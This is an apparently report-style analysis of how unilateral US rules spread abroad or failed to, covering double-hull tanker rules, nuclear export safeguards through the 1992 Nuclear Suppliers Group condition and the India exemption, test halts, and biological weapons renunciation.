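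The United States had less leverage over existing ships. An owner whose tanker had grown too old for American ports could send it to Europe or Asia. Countries without a similar rule therefore risked receiving the ships that the United States had turned away, which gave them a reason to adopt one. Bank-secrecy states had less reason to copy American rules against money laundering, because they profited from the business those rules drove out.

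### Agreement at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency that regulates shipping. Its main treaty on pollution from ships, MARPOL, dates from 1973, with important additions in 1978. The United States had proposed double hulls before, without success. Mitchell (1995) explains in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* that shipping states agreed to require separate ballast tanks largely to avoid the more expensive American proposal.

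The United States proposed double hulls again in November 1990, this time after writing them into its own law. Other governments could no longer keep double hulls out of the tanker business by voting no. A no vote would only leave shipowners with two rules instead of one, and shipowners had reason to prefer one because a tanker may visit many countries in a year. Public alarm over the Exxon Valdez also helped the proposal, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the law.

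On 6 March 1992 the IMO's members adopted two amendments to MARPOL, Regulation 13F for new ships and Regulation 13G for existing ones. Both give ship size in deadweight tons, a measure of how much a ship can carry.

| | American law | MARPOL amendments |
|---|---|---|
| New large tankers | Double hull | Double hull, or another design that the IMO accepts as equally safe |
| Applies to orders placed | After 30 June 1990 | From 6 July 1993 |
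| Existing single-hull tankers | Most large ones must leave American trade at 23 to 28, depending on the year | Extra protection at 25, double hull or equivalent at 30 |
| Existing ships covered | All sizes, with later dates for small vessels | Crude oil carriers of 20,000 deadweight tons or more, and carriers of refined products of 30,000 or more |

The amendments came quickly partly because governments did not have to negotiate a new treaty. Under MARPOL's tacit amendment procedure, a change takes effect for every member that does not object by a set date.

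The United States objected to the international rule it had proposed and stayed formally outside it. It withheld its acceptance of the 1992 amendments and, in February 2002, of a further set adopted in 2001. MarineLink, a shipping news service, reported two main reasons: the IMO accepted the mid-deck tanker, which has double sides and an extra deck inside the cargo tank instead of a double bottom, and it used a different timetable for retiring old ships. The National Research Council expected the US position to make little difference in American waters because, except for large tankers that unloaded offshore, American law already excluded most ships at or before the age when Regulation 13G began to affect them.

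The EU later sped up the international phase-out of single-hull tankers. In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany, and the European Commission warned that old ships banned from American waters would move to European routes. Under EU pressure, the IMO adopted a faster timetable in 2001. In November 2002 the Prestige, another single-hull tanker, broke up off Spain. The next year the EU acted without waiting for the IMO, as the US had in 1990. It barred single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports and brought forward the final date for most other single-hull tankers to 2010. The IMO adopted a similar timetable within months, more quickly than it had followed the US.

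The speed of the original change left gaps in the safety rules. The National Research Council analysed nineteen double-hull designs and found that four could become unstable while loading or unloading. All four had cargo tanks that ran the full width of the ship. Tankers with this layout would also spill about twice as much oil on average in an accident as double-hull ships with divided tanks. More than half of the double-hull tankers below 160,000 deadweight tons had this layout, which the rules allowed because regulators had written the design standards for single hulls. The council criticised the United States for leading on the double-hull requirement but not on the technical guidelines needed to carry it out.

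### Checking ships instead of voyages

A government can check whether a tanker has a double hull without tracking it at sea. A classification society, a private body that certifies ships, has to approve the drawings that shipbuilders work from. The ship then carries a pollution-prevention certificate that records its hull type, and inspectors in any port can compare the certificate with the hull.

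By the 1990s many ports had inspectors. European countries had coordinated their inspections since 1982, and Latin American and Asia-Pacific countries, including China, signed similar agreements in 1992 and 1993. The National Academies, the council's parent body, counted more than 40,000 inspections in 1994 across Europe, the Americas and Australia. The inspecting countries also shared information, so an owner could not easily hide a bad ship by sending it to a different port.

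The best evidence that this kind of rule works comes from an earlier set of oil rules. Most of the oil that ships put into the sea came from routine operations, not accidents. After unloading, a tanker's captain filled some of the empty cargo tanks with seawater for ballast and washed out others. The water mixed with the oil left on the tank walls, about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, and the captain pumped the mixture overboard before reaching the next port. This put 400 tons of oil into the sea on an average voyage.

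Governments tried to stop this by limiting discharges and by regulating equipment. Under MARPOL, a captain may release no visible oil within 50 miles of the coast, no more than 60 litres per mile farther out, and no more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity over the whole ballast voyage. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, the last limit is less than 7 tons. New tankers also had to have segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches the oil.

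Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found that ships complied far better with the rule requiring segregated tanks than with limits on oil discharges, even though the limits were cheaper to follow. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, and most shipping states opposed them. Oil companies supported the discharge limits, and careful crews could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. According to Mitchell's figures, cited in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), ships released from three to more than thirty times the legal amount from 1954 to 1978, when governments relied on discharge limits. Compliance with the segregated tank rule was "almost perfect".

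The comparison is unusually strong because MARPOL applied both rules to the same countries over the same period, and owners had a financial reason to break either one. Mitchell therefore attributes the difference to the design of the rules. Nobody could watch every tanker on the high seas at night, but an inspector could check whether a ship had the required ballast tanks. The equipment rule also let port states detain a ship that broke it, while violations on the high seas usually went to the courts of the country where the ship was registered.

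Scholars disagree about how much the threat of detention mattered. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, notes that governments rarely used it. He gives more weight to shipbuilders and classification societies, which treated the international standard as their own although no law obliged them to. A ship without proper classification could not get the insurance it needed to trade. The owner also decided only once, when ordering the ship, because nobody can remove a built-in ballast tank before each voyage. Downs and colleagues had argued four years earlier that inspection and the power to detain ships were critical to the rule's success, because a day's detention cost an owner about $20,000, far more than the usual fine. The rarity of detentions does not show that the threat was unimportant, since owners may have complied to avoid it. Private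 certification was probably the main reason new ships complied, because the builder had to satisfy a classification society before delivery. Detention mattered more for old ships whose owners might put off the expense.

Mitchell studied ballast tanks, but a double hull has the same useful features. An owner builds it once, cannot easily remove it and cannot hide its absence. Discharges were still a problem in 2003, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cited an estimate that illegal routine discharges from ships put more than eight times as much oil into the sea every year as the Exxon Valdez had spilled.

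### Why the liability rules stayed American

The Act's liability rules worried shipowners at least as much as the hull rule. According to Archer's *Oil Tankers & Pollution Laws* (1996), the Act raised the federal limit on an owner's liability from $150 per gross ton to $1,200, so the owner of a tanker of 100,000 gross tons faced a bill of up to $120 million instead of $15 million. The limit did not apply if the spill involved gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules, and industry analysts argued that almost every spill involves such a breach. States could go further, and 17 of the 24 coastal states already imposed unlimited liability in 1990.

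Most other shipping nations followed two international conventions, under which the shipowner pays up to a fixed limit and a fund financed by companies that receive oil covers further claims up to a second limit. The United States had never joined these conventions, and the 1990 Act moved US law further from them. The Act made the shipowner liable under federal law, but not the cargo owner.

Some shipowners said they would stop serving the United States. Shell suspended its own shipments to the mainland, though not those of its American subsidiary, and the Danish company Maersk withdrew its crude oil tankers. The boycott had little effect, and American oil imports by sea rose by 19 per cent between 1990 and 1994, according to the National Research Council. The American market was large enough to make foreign owners accept the liability rules in American waters, but other countries did not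 adopt those rules.

The main difference between the Act's double-hull rule, which spread, and its liability rules, which did not, is that a hull goes everywhere with the ship, while liability depends on where the oil is spilled. Market size cannot explain why only the hull rule spread, because both relied on access to the same ports. An owner could buy extra insurance for American voyages and sail to Rotterdam the next month under European rules. Complying with the American liability law did not change how anyone handled claims in Europe, so it never became a de facto standard that other governments could write into law.

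The two rules also affected competition differently. An owner who had paid for a double hull had to compete on other routes with cheaper single-hull ships, so he had reason to want double hulls required everywhere. The liability rules applied to every tanker that entered American waters, whoever owned it, so they didn't put American trade at a disadvantage that similar laws abroad would have removed.

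Other governments had little to gain from copying the American liability rules in any case. Their own conventions had been paying claims since the 1970s and spread the cost between shipowners and oil companies, while the American system exposed shipowners to liabilities that they feared no insurer would cover. The United States also had no single liability rule. Joining the conventions would have meant accepting liability limits that many coastal US states had rejected, and Congress had just confirmed the states' right to reject them. In Bach and Newman's terms, American regulators had coherence on hulls, where one federal standard applied in every port, but not on liability.

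## Nuclear export conditions from 1946 to 1992

The United States had leverage in nuclear energy because other countries wanted to buy its technology and fuel, just as it had leverage over tanker owners because they wanted to enter its ports. In 1946 it refused to share either the technology or the fuel. From 1954 it sold reactors and fuel to countries that accepted inspection. In 1978 it demanded much wider inspection, and the other large suppliers took more than ten years to agree to the same condition.

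Nuclear technology is hard to control because power stations and bombs use the same materials. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Enrichment plants raise that share to a few per cent for most power reactors, or to about 90 per cent for weapons. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which reprocessing plants can extract from used fuel for use in new fuel or bombs.

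### The Baruch Plan and the 1946 Act

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, to design international control of atomic energy. Their advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspecting national plants would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. It would spread its plants among several countries so no state would hold them all if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

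Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a harsher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States would have learned what its rival had before giving up anything. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with governments banning nuclear weapons and destroying them within three months before they discussed controls. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

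*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that there were more than enough reasons for the 1946 US-Soviet talks on international control of atomic energy to fail. Any sequence of steps toward control would have given one side an early advantage. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Support in Washington was weak because many officials wanted the bomb to defend Europe and expected the United States to be the only country with it for years. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

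A fairer version of the Baruch Plan would probably have failed too. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. This weakens a lesson that some researchers draw for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's argument that a plan that locks in one country's technological lead cannot be expected to look fair to that country's rivals. The Baruch Plan did look unfair to the Soviet Union, but that may not be why it failed.

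While the talks were under way, Congress made them harder by passing the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, often called the McMahon Act. The act gave the government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb. It also banned any exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" existed. Anyone who passed on secrets to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Truman administration was offering in New York to place the bomb under international control, but it would have needed a new law to do so.

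The United States also tried to keep uranium from other countries. Together with Britain and Canada, it arranged to buy the output of the Belgian Congo and later of South Africa and Australia. For several years the three bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc, according to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* by David Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped draft the agency's founding statute and then worked there for 25 years. The arrangement did not stop the Soviet Union, which had its own uranium and spies in the American programme, from testing a bomb in August 1949. Some officials, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the American programme, had thought a Soviet bomb might take 20 years. In 1963 South Africa broke with the other suppliers and sold uranium to France without inspections, at a third of the price that Canada had quoted. Canada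 had lost the sale because it insisted on inspections.

### Britain builds its own bomb

American nuclear secrecy affected Britain, an ally, as much as it affected the Soviet Union. During the war, Britain had paused its own bomb project and sent its scientists to join the American one, but after August 1946 American officials could no longer share the results. They also objected to a British nuclear plant, which they called insecure and incompatible with the UN talks.

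On 8 January 1947, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to develop an atomic bomb. Britain was close to bankruptcy, and the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

The Act was only one reason for Britain's decision to build a bomb. In *What's the Context?* (2022), British government historians also point to fear of the Soviet Union and the lack of any defence alliance with the United States before 1949. Prestige mattered too. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". In November 1945, Winston Churchill had told Parliament he assumed it was already agreed that Britain would make a bomb, and nobody challenged him. Britain would probably have wanted a bomb under any American law, but because the Act ended cooperation, it could get one only by building it alone.

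### Reactors and fuel in return for inspection

By 1953 the policy of refusal was also failing commercially. The Soviet Union and Britain were starting on their first nuclear power stations, and Norway and the Netherlands, which had taken no part in the wartime project, had jointly built a research reactor. American companies feared losing foreign customers to the British and Canadians. In December President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would take nuclear material from the great powers' military stocks and distribute it for peaceful use. He called the policy Atoms for Peace.

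In 1954, Congress replaced the 1946 Act with *Public Law 703*, which allowed the government to sign cooperation agreements with other countries. Turkey signed the first in May 1955, and by the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. Buyers promised to use what they received only for peaceful purposes and accepted safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check whether they kept that promise.

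The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) established* traces the method to the controls that the US Atomic Energy Commission introduced for its own plants in 1948. A plant operator records all the nuclear material that enters, leaves and remains on the site. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements and calculate the difference:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

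Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 60. It should have 90 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 88, they have to explain the missing 2 kilograms, which may be a measuring error or may mean that someone has taken plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out most inspections today, assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms. In a large reprocessing plant, which handles tonnes of plutonium a year, ordinary measuring errors can exceed that amount. Inspectors therefore also send samples to a laboratory in Austria and put metal seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them.

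### A rival comes to support the rule

The Soviet Union at first rejected the proposed agency. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that Atoms for Peace would spread material for bombs around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, had to explain to his secretary of state that Molotov understood the technology better than the secretary did. Smith wrote that when the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent this spread, the best answer was that "ways could be found".

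In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with or without Soviet participation. The United States began drafting a statute with Britain, France, Canada and four other countries, chosen largely because they produced uranium. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, when it could still influence the text but could no longer stop the agency from being created. In October 1956, 81 countries approved the statute, and the IAEA opened in 1957.

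The IAEA had very little to do at first. Congress preferred to sell directly to countries it trusted, so American inspectors checked most American exports. Western Europe's new nuclear organisation, Euratom, ran its own inspections, designed to meet American demands because its members needed American fuel. The IAEA's first inspection agreement, in 1959, covered one small Japanese reactor. India and other developing countries distrusted foreign controls, and Fischer (2007) reports that they accepted IAEA safeguards only when these became a condition of getting American technology. Under the first general rules, from 1961, inspectors had to give at least a week's notice, and the host government could choose their route and have officials accompany them everywhere.

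The Soviet Union had called these safeguards a "spider's web" for trapping poor countries, but in 1963 it unexpectedly gave the safeguards its full support. Fischer suggests three likely reasons. Relations with the United States had improved after the Cuban missile crisis. China had become a harsh critic of the Soviet Union after receiving Soviet help with its bomb. Above all, the Soviet Union worried about West Germany's growing nuclear industry and wanted the same controls applied there, even though it had little reason to help the United States.

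The Soviet Union had also been competing for customers. By 1968 it had cooperation agreements with 26 countries. It required no inspections, but it made buyers return their used fuel, so they could not keep the plutonium in it.

Officials in Washington knew that selling reactors could help other countries build bombs. John Hall, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's international division, argued that the United States should not withdraw from the policy because other suppliers would sell with fewer precautions. Summerscales (2026) is more critical, and says in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that France, India and Pakistan used peaceful assistance to build weapons. India is the clearest example. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor from Canada. The United States supplied the heavy water, a material that some reactors need. Canada and the United States had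 asked only for a promise of peaceful use.

### The gap that the 1978 Act tried to close

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material (full-scope safeguards). The treaty also restricted members' exports, which gave the United States leverage over its allies. The United States could not lawfully keep fuelling reactors in West Germany, Italy and Belgium unless those countries accepted the new safeguards, and all three ratified the treaty in 1975.

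Countries outside the treaty had an easier choice. They could buy a reactor under safeguards and secretly build a second one beside it, which the supplier's inspectors had no right to see.

| Rule | What a buyer without nuclear weapons had to open to inspection |
|---|---|
| American agreements from 1955 | The reactors and fuel it bought |
| NPT, for members | All its nuclear material |
| NPT, for exports to non-members | The imported material, and any material made with the imports |
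| American law from 1978 | All its peaceful nuclear activities |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group from 1992 | All its current and future nuclear activities |

After India's test, the main exporters began meeting in London in 1975, and they became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France had not joined the NPT and refused to require full-scope safeguards. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, promised France that the group would act only by consensus, according to declassified papers published by the Wilson Center. The United States then stayed out of a dispute between Canada and France over full-scope safeguards because it did not want to isolate France. The group's first guidelines, published in 1978, did not require full-scope safeguards.

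The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-242*, took effect as law on 10 March 1978. It unilaterally banned American exports of reactors, nuclear fuel and sensitive technology to any country without nuclear weapons unless the buyer kept IAEA safeguards on "all peaceful nuclear activities", as the U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures* puts it. Congress also told the president to take "immediate and vigorous steps" to win over other countries, and it offered buyers a reliable supply of fuel if they complied.

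### Why other suppliers declined

The United States had less leverage over nuclear buyers in 1978 than in 1955 because they had more alternative suppliers. Until the early 1970s it had been almost the only seller of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc. In 1974 it stopped accepting new orders because its plants had no spare capacity, which alarmed foreign customers. By then the Soviet Union was selling enrichment services to Western Europe. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were building enrichment plants through a joint company, Urenco, and France was leading another group, Eurodif. French and West German companies, which had learned to build reactors from American designs, now competed with American companies for customers. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, which had not joined the NPT, reactors and the technology for both enrichment and reprocessing.

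In a draft letter of September 1976 (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1976), the White House argued that without being "reliable and competitive suppliers" the United States would lack the leverage to make other countries accept its stricter terms. The 1978 Act was meant to offer both reliable supply and strict terms, but customers had reason to doubt that supply would be reliable, because Congress had just changed the conditions for fuel they had already arranged to buy.

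Other sellers could profit from the American rule, as France did in India. The United States had built a power station at Tarapur and promised to fuel it. India would not accept full-scope safeguards, so American law stopped the shipments, and in 1982 France agreed to supply the fuel instead. India kept its secret plants closed to inspectors, and the United States lost the customer. Simmons described the same incentive to refuse rules against money laundering.

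In 1981 the congressional auditor, GAO, reported that the Act had not been "widely accepted abroad". The United States also could not exert the kind of pressure that spread the double-hull rule, because American conditions on reactor sales had no effect on reactors bought from France.

### What changed by 1992

West Germany moved first among the large European suppliers. One of its officials told British diplomats that it would probably announce a full-scope condition at the NPT's 1990 review conference. According to a summary of the British file, *Page 37 from FCO 177-779* (2023), the change would have little practical effect because West Germany already applied strict safeguards to its exports. It also planned exceptions for existing contracts. By October 1991 Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had adopted the condition, and Italy intended to follow. *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96*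 (2023) records that Germany, with Australian support, proposed writing the condition into the suppliers' guidelines. France's change mattered most because its refusal had blocked consensus since the 1970s.

By then, suppliers also stood to lose fewer sales by requiring full-scope safeguards. After the Cold War, Argentina and Brazil gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. That left India, Israel and Pakistan as the only important customers that the requirement would exclude. Orders for new nuclear power stations had nearly stopped in most Western countries after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. This gave suppliers a stronger reason to look for business abroad, but few of the excluded countries offered much.

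The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, after the Gulf War, made the matter urgent. Iraq had ratified the NPT in 1969 and was already under full-scope safeguards, but IAEA inspectors had missed the programme, even though some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site they visited regularly to count reactor fuel. They could check only the plants that Iraq had declared and, inside those plants, only agreed "strategic points". West Germany and Japan had insisted on such limits when governments designed the system around 1970, because they feared industrial espionage and did not want inspections that their competitors in nuclear-armed states would escape.

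The American condition of 1978 would not have stopped Iraq, which already met it on paper. Iraq had bought much of its equipment as ordinary industrial goods. A new list of about 65 "dual-use" items, which have both nuclear and other industrial uses, addressed this problem more directly. The IAEA also began to look for undeclared work. Inspectors now wipe surfaces inside facilities and take samples of water, soil and vegetation. Laboratories can identify as little as a few millionths of a billionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium in these samples.

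The suppliers adopted both measures in Warsaw on 3 April 1992, fourteen years after the American Act. Twenty-seven countries took part, according to a British minister's reply to Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 July 1992 vol 211 c735W*, 1992). The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) made full-scope safeguards "a necessary condition for all significant, new nuclear exports" to countries without nuclear weapons. Like the group's other guidelines, the condition is not a treaty, and each government enforces it through its own export licences. Members can make exceptions when a reactor's safety is at risk.

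The rule also did not apply to older contracts. At a 1993 meeting in Lucerne, Germany and Russia disagreed over whether those contracts should have a fixed end date. They settled for "best endeavours", according to *Pages 198-201 from FCO 177-1349* (2023), a summary of another British file. Russia later built two large reactors at Kudankulam in India under a 1988 agreement.

### The exemption for India

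In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would resume nuclear trade with India. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and open only the civilian plants, which included 14 of its 22 reactors, to the IAEA. India would therefore still not meet the export condition that the United States had set in 1978 and spent fourteen years persuading other countries to adopt.

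The Bush administration wanted India as a partner against China's growing power. It also hoped for reactor sales, which mattered to the American nuclear industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* describes that industry as increasingly dependent on foreign customers and suppliers. Congress changed American law in 2006, but the suppliers' rule remained. The administration asked the suppliers' group for an exemption, which required the agreement of all 45 members. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter terms. The group granted the exemption on 6 September 2008, after India repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. France signed an agreement with India that month, ten days before the United States did.

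The rule did constrain the United States, which wrote it, to some extent. The United States spent three years obtaining an exemption for India when it could have ignored a guideline that no court enforces. But it got the exemption by pressing for it, and a smaller supplier with the same request would probably have failed. Other members also learned that strategic interests could outweigh the condition. After the India decision, China agreed to sell Pakistan two more reactors without asking for an exemption. It maintained that an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 already covered the sale.

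## Unilateral halts to nuclear tests and biological weapons

The United States could stop selling reactor fuel to India, but it had nothing to withhold from the Soviet Union that would prevent a Soviet nuclear test. It could only set an example or negotiate. In 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests and invited the United States to match it, and in 1963 the United States made a similar offer. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. A treaty limiting nuclear tests followed in 1963 and one banning biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty from the day it took effect.

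### The test halt of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished an intense series of tests, and it reserved the right to resume if the Americans went ahead with their scheduled series. President Eisenhower was angry but interested. According to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), he went ahead with the American series and had more tests added in case he decided on a pause afterwards. In August he announced that the United States would stop testing on 31 October.

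Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about who would gain from a test halt. The Defense Department thought it would hurt the United States militarily. James Killian, the president's science adviser, argued that it would help, because the country was ahead and would stay ahead if nobody tested. Eisenhower also had to consider foreign opinion, since American insistence on testing made it easy for the Soviet Union to look peaceful.

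Both governments hurried to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first days of November, after the halt had officially begun. Eisenhower took no action over the November tests. The halt rested only on public statements, and neither side could inspect the other.

Scientists had used some of the last American tests to find out whether seismographs could tell an underground explosion from a small earthquake. The results, which reached Eisenhower in January 1959, showed that instruments could reliably detect underground explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not 5 as experts had believed. Twenty kilotons is more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so a country might test powerful weapons in secret. Eisenhower concluded that a treaty would need far more detection stations or would have to leave out the explosions that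 instruments could not reliably detect.

American negotiators also wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union called this spying. Inspectors might have discovered how much it had exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections, while the United States had suggested 20 (Time, *Test Ban Chronology*).

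The halt continued without an agreement. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to test, though it still refrained. In April 1961 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had probably not cheated, because exposure would have done it too much political damage. But in May Robert Komer, an aide in Kennedy's White House, wrote that the military case for testing rested on the growing risk that the Soviet Union would test in secret while the United States did nothing, rather than on what the United States would learn from its own tests.

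After a hostile summit in Vienna that June, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets would appear to be at fault. The Soviet Union moved first, announcing on 30 August that it would resume testing and exploding a bomb two days later. The United States began underground tests on 15 September.

McDonnell considers the new seismic evidence arguably the most important reason for the collapse. It explains why American officials lost confidence in the halt, but the Soviet Union ended it, and its negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, gave a different reason. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, he said the United States was ahead in weapons development and the Soviet Union could not let it keep that advantage. A halt that preserves one side's lead does give the other side a reason to end it, and although Tsarapkin's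 explanation was self-serving, it matches what Killian had told Eisenhower in 1958.

### The treaty of 1963

Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere without inspectors, because wind carries its radioactive debris across borders, where they can collect and identify it. In April 1959 the United States therefore proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, but Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected it. In August 1962 the United States and Britain drafted a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea but not underground. The Soviet Union accepted it eleven months later.

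The two sides first made one more attempt at a complete ban. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote that he would accept two to four inspections a year, which he believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered. Dean, who had held the conversations informally and without an interpreter, insisted that he had said eight to ten. The sides were now much closer than in 1960, but neither would move further.

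In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes him as adding, "We will not be the first to resume."

The Moscow talks opened on 15 July. Khrushchev immediately ruled out any inspections, even the two or three he had accepted before, and the negotiators turned to the 1962 draft. Within two days they had settled their main differences over its text. The United States gave up a clause that allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Soviet Union accepted one that let a country withdraw. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after Kennedy's speech, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

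The treaty allowed both sides to keep developing weapons through underground tests. In the month it was signed, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing for larger underground tests.

### Can one side start a chain of restraint?

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, had already proposed a way for hostile states to reduce tension without negotiating everything first, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). One state takes a conciliatory step, large enough for its rival to notice but small enough to be safe, and invites the rival to match it. If the rival does, the first state takes a bigger step, and so on. If the rival does nothing, the first state can reverse its step without much harm to its security.

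The sociologist Amitai Etzioni's article "The Kennedy Experiment" applied this idea to 1963. Kennedy's test halt was the best-known step. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* also lists reciprocal reductions in defence budgets, bomb material production and troops in Central Europe. It notes that Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson. According to Russia Matters, the two governments consulted informally about such steps but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. Khrushchev described the approach as "a policy of reciprocal example".

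Etzioni thought the exchange slowed that autumn partly because it had raised public hopes faster than the Kennedy administration wanted. West Germany and other allies also objected, and an election year was approaching.

The main objection is that both governments already wanted a test ban. Khrushchev wrote in December 1962 that it was time to end nuclear tests "once and for all", according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). The treaty text was almost a year old by the time of Kennedy's pledge. Kennedy announced the Moscow talks in the same speech as the pledge, so the pledge cannot have brought them about. The New York Review of Books gives more weight to the shock of the missile crisis and to Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. The United States also gave up little by making the pledge, since it had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous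 November.

Kennedy's speech may still have helped. Khrushchev praised it warmly to the chief American negotiator, and evidence of American goodwill could have helped him defend a compromise at home. But the missile crisis also came between the 1962 draft and its acceptance, and one case is not enough to separate their effects. The earlier halt fits Osgood's theory less well, because the United States matched the Soviet step in 1958 but no bigger steps followed. American officials spent much of the next three years worrying about secret tests that had probably not happened.

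### Why biological weapons seemed cheap to give up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, limit its biological research to defence, such as vaccines, and dispose of its stocks. It destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972. Unlike Kennedy's pledge, Nixon's did not depend on what other countries did.

The decision followed a review of more than six months, the government's first of the subject in over 15 years. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), Nixon said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. A commander has little use for a weapon that may spread to his own side. The United States also kept its defensive research and its nuclear weapons, which could deter a biological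 attack. Nixon assured Americans that the decision would not leave them open to surprise, because the intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes.

Britain had already drafted a separate treaty on biological weapons, which governments had until then always discussed together with chemical weapons. Nixon endorsed the draft's aims. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States. The two governments removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

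The United States had refused to sign an unverified ban on underground tests because secret Soviet tests might have eroded its nuclear lead. It accepted an unverified ban on biological weapons, probably because it had already decided to do without them. The treaty required it to give up nothing more, and any Soviet promise was a gain.

### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Some belonged to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian only in name. At least seven or eight plants could start making biological agents by the thousands of tons within a year of an order to prepare for war.

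The Soviet programme used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, although its stocks still contained only unmodified strains. Its bombers could reach Europe and China but not the continental United States, apart from Alaska.

The records of the Soviet decision are still secret, so historians have relied largely on former Biopreparat staff, who took no part in making it. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) cites the threats the leadership saw abroad and the way the Soviet military acquired weapons as reasons for the decision. He also argues that biologists exploited military interest to bring genetic engineering into a country whose biology had fallen behind. None of these motives depended on whether the United States had a programme of its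 own.

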